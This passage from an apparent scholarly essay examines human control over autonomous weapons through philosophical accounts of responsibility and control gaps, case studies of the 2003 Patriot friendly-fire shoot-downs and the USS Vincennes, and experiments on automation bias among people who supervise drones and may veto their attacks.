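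Definitions like this one have a problem with overdetermination, where either of two things would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a general would have sent the drone if the colonel had not. The drone would then have gone out even without the colonel's order, so the colonel fails the second condition and does not have robust tracking control over its deployment. Himmelreich sets this problem aside by assuming an idealised chain of command in which no two people's areas of control overlap.

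The assumption may be harmless for commanders, but it does not fit a drone with two safeguards. If the software would have held fire for a child, the attack would have stopped whether or not the supervisor pressed the button. So by installing a good child detector, engineers would take away the supervisor's robust tracking control over whether the attack stopped. A different definition could say that the supervisor and the detector controlled this together, because the attack would have gone ahead if both had failed to respond, but it would give part of the control to a machine.

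### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the search for someone to hold responsible has distracted philosophers from the real problem. They argue that there can be no responsibility gaps, cases where blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. In cases that look like gaps, either the harm was a blameless accident or someone who acted earlier, such as a careless engineer, is indirectly to blame.

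Veluwenkamp and Hindriks move too quickly from what is fitting to what there is reason to do. If a stranger pulls someone out of a river and disappears, thanks are fitting even if the rescued person can never find the stranger to give them. Their criticism of Himmelreich is more convincing. On his definition, a machine's action leaves a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks that blame is missing when a young child does damage.

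They propose worrying about control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, should imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drone cannot do this, but it can behave as though it did, for instance by holding fire when a child appears. How much control an agent needs depends on risk, so it has a gap if it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type.

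A control gap can be latent, meaning it exists before anything goes wrong. If the drone ignored children and its supervisor was reading messages, there was a gap that afternoon even though no child was hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. They can build in safety barriers, restrict where a machine operates, or give operators the understanding and the means to intervene. In principle, they can also make the machine a moral agent.

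Suppose the drone fails to detect one child in 20 and an attentive supervisor misses one in 10. If their failures are independent, both will miss only one child in 200. But they may rely on the same video, and smoke that hides a child from the software may hide the child from the supervisor too. If the supervisor misses every child that the drone misses, both will still miss one in 20.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this account would admit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines may have to meet a higher standard, since we might forgive flaws in people that we would not accept in a machine. This answers the objection, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether one child in 200 is acceptable.

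The account has a bigger limitation when the question is whether the *supervisor* has control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks count changes to the surroundings as a proper way to close a gap, and for safety they are right. If soldiers had cleared the street, the drone would have put no children at risk, even with an inattentive supervisor. But clearing the street would not have given that supervisor any control over the drone.

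Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. An epistemic responsibility gap occurs when it is difficult to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. If a missile had killed a child and investigators could not establish whether the supervisor had been looking, they would face an epistemic gap. If the supervisor had a veto but the picture had frozen, that would plausibly be a control misalignment, whether or not anyone died.

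### The weapon as an extension of the will

For Wood, the most important decisions come before launch. He thinks people can control a weapon they cannot stop, because a weapon can extend its user's will. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A soldier who knows this can send it where there are no building sites, or at night when farmers have gone home. The soldier can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings that rule out an attack. Each restriction brings what the weapon might do closer to what the soldier wants.

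If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood still regards the weapon as under control. He compares the soldier to someone who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing civilians may be inside. Borrowing Sean Welsh's terms, he says people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

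If Wood is right, the commander could have controlled the drone by learning its limits and choosing the time and place of the attack accordingly. Disconnecting the supervisor's veto would not have reduced that control.

The comparison with a grenade works only over short periods. Suppose a child has a one in 1,000 chance of entering the blast area in any given minute. The chance is about one in 12,000 during the five seconds before a grenade explodes, but about 30 per cent during a six-hour patrol. Wood accepts that longer delays call for more precautions. But if a child unexpectedly arrives at four o'clock, a supervisor with a veto can respond, while a commander who only took precautions at noon cannot. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, disagrees with Wood and would ban weapons that nobody can override, but such a ban would achieve little if the supervisor never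 looks at the screen.

Wood also says that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. This is sensible, but it limits his conclusion. He has shown that a commander can control the drone without a veto, but not whether anyone controlled what would happen to a child.

He contrasts systems that extend a person's will with systems that people offload their will onto. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets. Analysts who defer to it become cogs in a machine, even though they formally make every decision. A supervisor who lets every attack go ahead without looking does much the same. The drone may then extend the commander's will while the supervisor offloads their own onto it.

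### Four versions of the strike

The table compares the four theories. In every version of the case, the commander wants to destroy the launcher and spare the children, understands the drone, has chosen the time and place with care, and accepts responsibility for the result. These assumptions satisfy the tracing condition and Wood's requirements. The veto also works in every version, and whoever would respond to a child is reliable enough to keep the risk acceptable. The column on robust tracking control covers situations where a child runs in.

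| Who would have responded to a child | Does the whole arrangement track the reason to spare children? | Does the supervisor have robust tracking control over whether the attack stops? | Is there a control gap? | Does the drone extend the commander's will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone and the supervisor | Yes | No, the drone would hold fire anyway | No | Yes |
| Only the drone | Yes | No, the drone would hold fire anyway | No | Yes |
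| Only the supervisor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results for robust tracking control look perverse. An inattentive supervisor who is reading messages has it when the drone would ignore a child, but an attentive supervisor lacks it when the drone would hold fire. Overdetermination explains the attentive supervisor's result. The inattentive supervisor has control because the test depends only on what an order *would* do if the supervisor gave it, not on whether the supervisor would give it. This matters little for Himmelreich's commander, who has already given the order, but a great deal for a supervisor who has never used the veto, as the comparison between satisfied and inattentive officers showed.

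His definition does better when we apply it to the commander and define the outcome as the drone going out and attacking the launcher unless a child runs in. In the first three versions, the commander's order would bring this about, and without the order the drone would stay at its base. If neither the drone nor the supervisor would respond to a child, the order would not bring it about, because the drone would attack even with a child there. These results match the tracking column, so the two theories are closer than they first appear.

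But if the outcome is simply that the drone attacks the launcher, the results reverse. The attack would then follow the order in every such situation only if nothing would have saved a child. So we have to say what the commander is supposed to control before we can decide whether a more responsive weapon gives the commander more control or less.

### Is a watching supervisor part of the process?

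The version in which only the supervisor would have responded is the hardest for anyone who wants to separate actual guidance from the power to intervene. The drone alone would fail the tracking condition, since it would have killed the child. The arrangement passes only because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the system that has to respond to reasons.

Fischer's way of separating processes seems to support considering the drone alone. If a driving instructor taking over is a different process from the learner steering, then a veto is a different process from a release without one. If everyone ready to intervene were part of the process, Black would be part of the process behind Jones's act. Jones and Black together would have produced that act whatever reasons Jones had against it, so their combined process would not be reasons-responsive, and Jones would lose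 the guidance control that Fischer says he has.

However, excluding the supervisor is hard to justify. Engineers could program the drone to release its missile twenty seconds after marking a target unless its child detector finds a child. The detector would then work as a veto. On the afternoon of the strike, it scanned the street and found no child near the launcher, so the release went ahead. We would naturally count the detector as part of the process that led to the attack. An attentive supervisor also scanned the street, found no child near the launcher and let the release go ahead. The supervisor is a person in another country, but neither fact is a good reason to include the detector and exclude the supervisor.

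We can include the supervisor in the process without including Black. Jones does not know about Black and has never taken responsibility for what Black might do to him. But the armed force posted the supervisor to watch for people near its targets, and it sends out the drone on that understanding. What belongs to a process therefore depends on whose action we are assessing. The armed force attacks using both the drone and the supervisor, and together they respond to the presence of children.

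If this is right, it weakens the contrast between actual guidance and the power to intervene, but only for attentive supervisors. They are actually watching, and their readiness to veto is part of the operating process, just as the detector's is. A supervisor who is reading messages can also stop the attack by pressing a button, but adding that supervisor does not make the process more responsive to children. So the theory about the actual process separates the two supervisors better than the theory about power does, even when the veto goes unused.

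The comparison with the detector creates a problem for anyone who wants to defend *human* supervision. The version in which only the drone would respond passes the tracking test with nobody watching and, like the automatic block for the air corridor, it raises the question of what a person adds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't need to answer this, because they allow a weapon to track the reasons of its designers rather than those of its operator. For those who insist on a person at the screen, the most likely answer is that people can notice a wider range of things. Engineers have to train or program a detector to recognise specific objects or events, while a person might notice a white flag, a school bus or a child under a blanket in someone's arms. But a supervisor has to notice them within 20 seconds, with enough time left to press the button.

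## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The evidence suggests that a crew chose to fire at the Tornado, and that Patriot fired at the F/A-18 by itself after an officer gave an order without realising what it would do. Neither seems to be a case in which supervisors simply failed to stop a weapon, although both can look like one.

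*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises the attack, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of Patriot crews after the two incidents.

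Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where more objects can be mistaken for a missile, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew's radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly at them. An IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal,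 which friendly aircraft answer automatically, brought no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. In the summary's words, the "crew launched the missile", which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

That wording suggests that people decided to fire. If so, there was no unused veto, and the crew's mistake was to approve a launch they should have refused. But the summary does not name the operating mode, and other evidence raises some doubt. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol during the war as "largely automatic". Hawley also treats automatic operation as normal at the time. Neither explains how this particular missile was fired.

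The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. The inquiry used it to mean that the battery was isolated, but FlightGlobal's (2004) report that the battery was operating "in autonomous mode" sounds as though the computer was in charge. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that made separate recommendations to operate Patriot manually rather than automatically and to avoid "autonomous fire units", which probably meant isolated ones.

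The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, none of them carelessness by the crew. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

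The computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of an IFF reply. A crew may have taken the missing reply as further evidence that the target was hostile, which would have meant counting it twice.

The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor.

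Accounts also differ on what the crew saw. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, cites Army sources who said the radar showed a cruise missile. Riggs was a television reporter who had travelled with a different Patriot battalion. The British inquiry had witness statements from American personnel, so its account is more reliable on this point.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which should have put a human back in the loop.

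On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, reports that an American early-warning aircraft was tracking both as friendly. Patriot did not match its own tracks to the early-warning aircraft's reports and listed the two jets as unknown. It then classed one of them as a ballistic missile that would land in the area it was defending.

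The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes an official summary from US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war. According to the summary, two batteries and their command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. But their agreement was weak evidence. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. It links these "ghost tracks" to the F/A-18 incident, and Hawley also blames radar interference. If they are right, the second radar helped cause the error, so its report could not serve as a check.

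The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot in the rush, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, and its seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The Patriot killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

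CNA and Riggs also describe an automatic launch after an order to make the launchers operational. CNA reports that the launch came a few seconds after the order, and both report that nobody checked the track data in time. The Washington Post reports that the command centre *ordered* the launch of two missiles. The accounts may be compatible, since Hawley calls the director's instruction "tantamount to an order to engage", and an official summary might describe the instruction by its effect. The automatic launch is better supported but not certain. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board concluded that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

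Hawley says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. He considers that judgment hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

On Hawley's account, the director's order helped produce the attack, because no launcher would have fired without it. Yet the director did not choose to attack anything, and knew even less about what the order would do than the person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. So contributing to an attack is not enough to control it, even when the attack could not have happened without that contribution.

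The tactical director also had an unused power to intervene, with a few seconds to cancel the order and then the missile's flight time to abort. But a person who thinks the launchers are only getting ready has no reason to cancel anything. Unlike the officer who reads a book on watch, the director knew which target the system had selected, but did not know that the system was about to fire.

### What a working veto needs

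A supervisor who is to stop a mistaken attack needs five things, and so does an operator who is asked to approve one.

| Requirement | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge and act | About a minute | A few seconds before launch, then the missile's flight |
| Information independent of the system's classification | Missing. The IFF result was already part of the classification | Available from the early-warning aircraft, but not used |
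| Understanding of the system's errors | Poor. Training did not focus on false alarms | Incomplete. Crews had seen false tracks, but the director misjudged the mode |
| Authority to refuse | Present. The rules allowed the crew to fire but did not require it | Apparently present, since the board faulted the director for not ending the engagement |
| Willingness to contradict the system | Doubtful, given training to trust it | Unclear, because the director did not mean to fire |

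Time is the easiest of these to write into a rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still fired. A minimum might rule out the worst arrangements, but more time helps only if the supervisor has something useful to do with it. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot.

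Information from outside the system mattered especially in Iraq because real missiles were so rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have displayed about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a missile symbol would have been almost as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. An operator who knew only that the system classified 99.98 per cent of sorties correctly would have trusted the symbol far too much.

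Crews in the F/A-18's area had some warning of this. Before the invasion, Riggs was with their battalion in Kuwait when a symbol for an incoming missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, which built Patriot, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. But according to his sources, the symbol on 2 April did not resemble any false track the crews had seen. It also had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on a battery's own position.

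Riggs also describes a refusal that saved an aircraft. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's radar reclassified the second F/A-18 from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, and their authority to refuse was doubtful. But they were further from the front and had more time, and they were willing to wait while they looked more closely at the flight data. That data included the target's speed, which suggests that a supervisor doesn't always need a separate sensor. Another reading from the same radar can expose a mistaken classification if the fault has not corrupted that reading too.

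The following day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White's F/A-18 saw 15 missile symbols at once. They had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire, but their commanders no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft. The commanders' distrust probably saved lives, but it would have been dangerous if one symbol had been a real missile. A supervisor's willingness to contradict a system is valuable only if they can tell when to do it. This account rests on unnamed sources, so it illustrates a working refusal but does not prove that one took place.

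### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system can operate with a high degree of automation, but in this case people identified the target and decided to fire. They made that decision about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

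As *Machine Failing* recounts, the official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported it descending towards the ship, like an attacking fighter. Congress and the Navy attributed this error to a tendency to ignore evidence that does not fit an expected attack. Later researchers have blamed too much information and badly designed displays.

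One design fault was that the display gave the aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator who read 9,000 feet had to remember or write down the previous figure and compare the two in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing.

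Another explanation involves track numbers, the labels that Aegis gives to aircraft. On one reconstruction, Aegis changed the airliner's number and gave the old one to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the American aircraft, which was descending. *Machine Failing* treats this as possible but unproven. It also reports the suggestion that the crew misread the airliner's decreasing distance as decreasing altitude.

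The Vincennes crew met one of Article 36's demands, since a person took positive action to start the attack, but they did not adequately understand the target. They controlled whether the ship fired but did not respond to the strongest reason not to fire, even though the evidence for it was in their own system. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the arrangement of people and machines failed to track that reason. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have helped, because the Vincennes already had people in that role.

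CNA makes the same point about other weapons. It found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and in its examples people decided to shoot. In one, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concludes that diplomats should worry less about human control and more about preventing mistaken attacks. That may be good advice about safety, but preventing mistakes, like clearing the street before the drone strike, need not give a supervisor more control.

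Another American cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely. Central Command described it that day as an apparent case of friendly fire, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. This account does not establish which mode the ship's weapons were in or whether anyone had a chance to veto the launch.

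### From active control to passive supervision

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that failures like these belong to a longer trend in which operators have moved from active control to passive supervision as armed forces have given more tasks to air-defence systems. They call the operators' remaining tasks "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have little to do for hours and then have to understand and correct a fast-moving machine within seconds. They add that each new system makes this arrangement seem more normal, so governments come to accept it without openly deciding to.

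Bode and Watts catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems from around the world, and also studied four systems, including Aegis and Patriot, that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. The catalogue is good evidence that machines now do more of the work, but it does not show how attentive operators are. They chose the four systems because of these failures and did not compare the failures with a sample of occasions when a supervisor caught an error, so their study does not measure how often supervision works. Experiments on automation bias address that question more directly.

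Hawley's experience supports their main finding. He writes that the Army required "positive human control" over Patriot for about 20 years without clearly defining it, and that people claimed to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console. Crews trained through rote drills and often moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He doubts that even well-trained people can supervise such systems reliably.

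However, an operator who fires the weapon can still be passive in the sense that matters here, if they accept a classification without being able to question it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado apparently launched the missile themselves, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case gave an order, but both relied on the system's mistaken description of the target.

Bode and Watts's remedy reflects this. They want international law to require operators to understand how a system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions. They add the possibility of aborting an attack almost as an afterthought. Their conditions cover most of the table above but leave the authority to intervene implicit. A supervisor who saw every mistake would still not prevent any if standing orders forbade a veto.

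Much of this is decided long before the supervisor's watch begins. *Machine Failing* blames a method of buying software in which military users comment on a system only when it is almost finished and too expensive to change. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours. If engineers leave out a warning that the system has renumbered a track, the supervisor won't get one, however closely they watch the console. Holding only the last person at the console responsible for such an error would repeat the mistake of the Navy's first investigation into the USS John S. McCain.

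### Why armed forces keep automatic modes

Hawley is not against automatic modes. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, having to approve each shot may overwhelm the operators. He thinks supervisors can also be overwhelmed when they trust the system too little and keep interfering. Even one ballistic missile may be too fast for an operator to take part in every step of the engagement. In these conditions, an unused veto may be a sign that the supervisor is doing the job properly.

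Patriot's record against real missiles in 2003 gives this argument some support. The Defense Science Board reports that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

But needing to respond quickly is different from needing to handle many missiles at once, and only the first clearly applied in Iraq. Nine missiles in 30 days is about one every three days. The Board acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, but it judged the protocol poorly suited to a war with so many friendly aircraft in the sky. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect them even if a supervisor missed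 a mistake.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each shot. Hawley notes that approval often took too long to be practical against ballistic missiles, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept, so it is unknown how the restriction would have affected missile defence.

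## Experiments on people who supervise machines and may overrule them

Decades of work with Patriot crews led Hawley to doubt that even well-trained people can supervise such a system. Experiments can test this more directly by giving people a machine that makes known mistakes and counting how many they stop. Several experiments use simulated drones to compare a human in the loop, which these researchers call *management by consent*, with a human on the loop, or *management by exception*. These are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale of automation that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, and the officer on the warship works at level 6.

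### Approving each attack or vetoing it

Heath Ruff and colleagues ran two early comparisons, published in 2002 and 2004, in which people supervised up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, management by consent, in which the supervisor must approve an action before it is carried out, gave the best performance and the best awareness of the situation in the 2002 study, but this advantage disappeared in the later one. So the two studies do not establish that a right to veto is worse than a duty to approve.

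In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell applied the veto to the release of weapons. Twelve people, including students, reserve officer cadets and serving military personnel, each guided four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with thirteen. Cummings and Mitchell assigned only three people to each of four levels of automation. At the lower three, the operator armed and fired every weapon. At the highest, the software did both, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could veto the action.

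Now and then, a message in a chat window announced that a target was no longer on the list. An operator with the veto had to connect that message with the box that appeared later. Each participant had about five chances to destroy a target wrongly, or roughly 60 in all. They wrongly destroyed eight targets, seven of them in the busier session.

The people with the veto destroyed more wrong targets than those at the two middle levels, and Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their evidence is thin. The difference between levels was not statistically significant, and the people at the lowest level, who fired everything by hand and worked from a table of text, also made more of these errors than the middle groups. The fairest comparison, between the veto group and the group that had the same graphical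 timeline but fired by hand, has three people on each side. The effect of workload is better supported, because everyone completed both sessions and the difference between the sessions was significant.

In a longer report for Boeing on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) add that management by exception did best on several measures even though it led to more strikes on friendly targets. A navy that chose a system by its overall score might therefore choose the one that struck friendly targets most often. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons and more appropriate for reconnaissance, where mistakes are less serious.

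Supervisors sometimes stay alert when a machine takes over. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment for the US Air Force in which people planned routes for one or three simulated drones. They took longer with high automation because they spent time checking the advice of an aid they knew to be imperfect. A good supervisor should behave this way, but these people were not under the time pressure of a weapon launch.

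### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

A much larger experiment used a task closer to air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each of these ten, and the features they needed to see were partly or completely hidden.

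After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Overall, people changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is less certain than the others because few participants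 had much background in AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions fully correctly.

Changing a wrong answer to a right one is good use of advice, so a high rate of switching does not by itself show automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at how often switches were improvements. Among people who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI, only about half of the relevant switches after an algorithm's advice were improvements. Among those who had done equally badly but knew a lot about AI, nearly 70 per cent were. This result is more useful for supervisors than the rate of switching, because it concerns whether people can tell good advice from bad.

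Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, but their data give some reason for caution. After AI advice, participants who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time. If five practice rounds can reveal a difference that large, months of training on one radar could matter a great deal.

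The task also differs from a veto. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, and nothing happened until they had finished. The officer on the warship sees the system's classification first, and the system fires if the officer does nothing. Both differences probably make it harder for the officer to disagree with the machine, so the survey may understate the problem for a supervisor who has only a veto.

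### Four ways to lose a working veto

The simplest failure is a lapse of vigilance, when a person stops noticing rare events because almost nothing happens. Two hundred engagements in six months is about one a day, with hours of inactivity in between. An officer's attention can lapse even when he wants to watch the display. Experiments with half-hour sessions or ten quick rounds cannot measure this well, and they probably overestimate how well supervisors perform. Shorter watches would reduce boredom, but they would not help with an officer who has decided that the system does not need watching.

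Automation bias can affect someone who is fully alert. The officer sees the word "missile" on the display and does not open the flight list. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that such over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, a commentary on national security, argues that the main danger of military AI, even when it is highly autonomous, is how people use and over-rely on it rather than the technology itself. One remedy, based on the design of the nine-country survey, is to ask supervisors for their own judgement before they see the machine's. A supervisor who watches a drone circle a town for an hour might have time for this, but an officer with eight seconds does not.

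An officer may also look, check and still fail to understand what is happening. Researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*, the ability to see events, grasp what they mean and predict what will come next. A veto depends heavily on prediction, because the supervisor must stop something that has not happened yet. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the people with the veto had fewer tasks and seemed to understand current events best, but they were no better than anyone else at predicting future ones.

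Supervising several weapons makes this worse. When Cummings and Mitchell's operators became overloaded, some concentrated on two drones at a time and ignored the others, while others tried to watch all four. One operator who tried to watch all four left a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six targets. An operator who concentrated on two at a time missed three. Ignoring half of the drones was the better strategy, but an operator has no practical veto over an armed drone while ignoring it.

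Even moving attention from one drone to another takes time. Ruff and Calhoun describe a display that helped people switch between two drones' cameras. It pulled back to a wide view and then flew in on the new location, instead of cutting straight to the new picture. The automatic version took seven and a half seconds, but people made better decisions about where to point the camera. A supervisor with 20 seconds to veto a strike could spend over a third of that time working out where the drone is.

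Finally, a supervisor may suspect a mistake and still not intervene, because that means trusting their own judgement over a machine that has nearly always been right. Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Leah Chong and colleagues, who found that people often blame themselves for bad results and go on relying on an AI that performs poorly. Fear of blame can also discourage a veto. If an officer cancels a shot at a real missile, the ship may be hit and everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas if the officer lets the system shoot down an airliner, at least part of the blame will fall on the system and the people who built it. Better displays would not remove this reluctance, but a captain could reduce it by promising in advance to defend any veto made in good faith.

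### Why a more reliable weapon can have a worse supervisor

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "the control problem" for the tendency of people who oversee a reliable machine to become complacent, over-reliant or too timid to challenge it. Reliability contributes to this because each correct result gives the supervisor another reason to think that checking is unnecessary, and fewer errors mean fewer chances to learn what an error looks like. According to ILANZ's conference slides, *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), operators eventually assume that the system is infallible, stop actively monitoring it, and get worse at detecting failures.

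On the warship, if 1 per cent of the system's attacks are wrong, the officer faces an error about once every three months. If engineers cut the rate to 0.1 per cent, an error occurs about once every two and a half years, by which time a different officer may well be at the console.

Whether the arrangement becomes more dangerous depends on whether the system's error rate falls proportionally faster than the share of errors the officer misses rises. Suppose the system is wrong in 1 per cent of attacks and the officer catches 90 per cent of its errors, so that one attack in 1,000 is a mistake that nobody stops. Engineers then halve the system's error rate, but the officer comes to trust it more and catches only 70 per cent of its errors. Unstopped mistakes rise to 1.5 in 1,000 attacks. If the engineers had instead cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, unstopped mistakes would have been no more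 frequent than at the start, even if the officer had caught none.

This helps to explain why Zerilli and colleagues argue that, outside certain special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human at the task. A machine that is only slightly better may make its supervisor careless without being good enough to work unsupervised. The threshold is sensible for safety, but a weapon that meets it is safe mainly because of how it selects targets, and its supervisor's veto may well be weaker than before.

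### What 200 engagements without a veto can show

The officer's clean record might still seem like evidence about the officer. An illustrative calculation shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how often the weapon errs.

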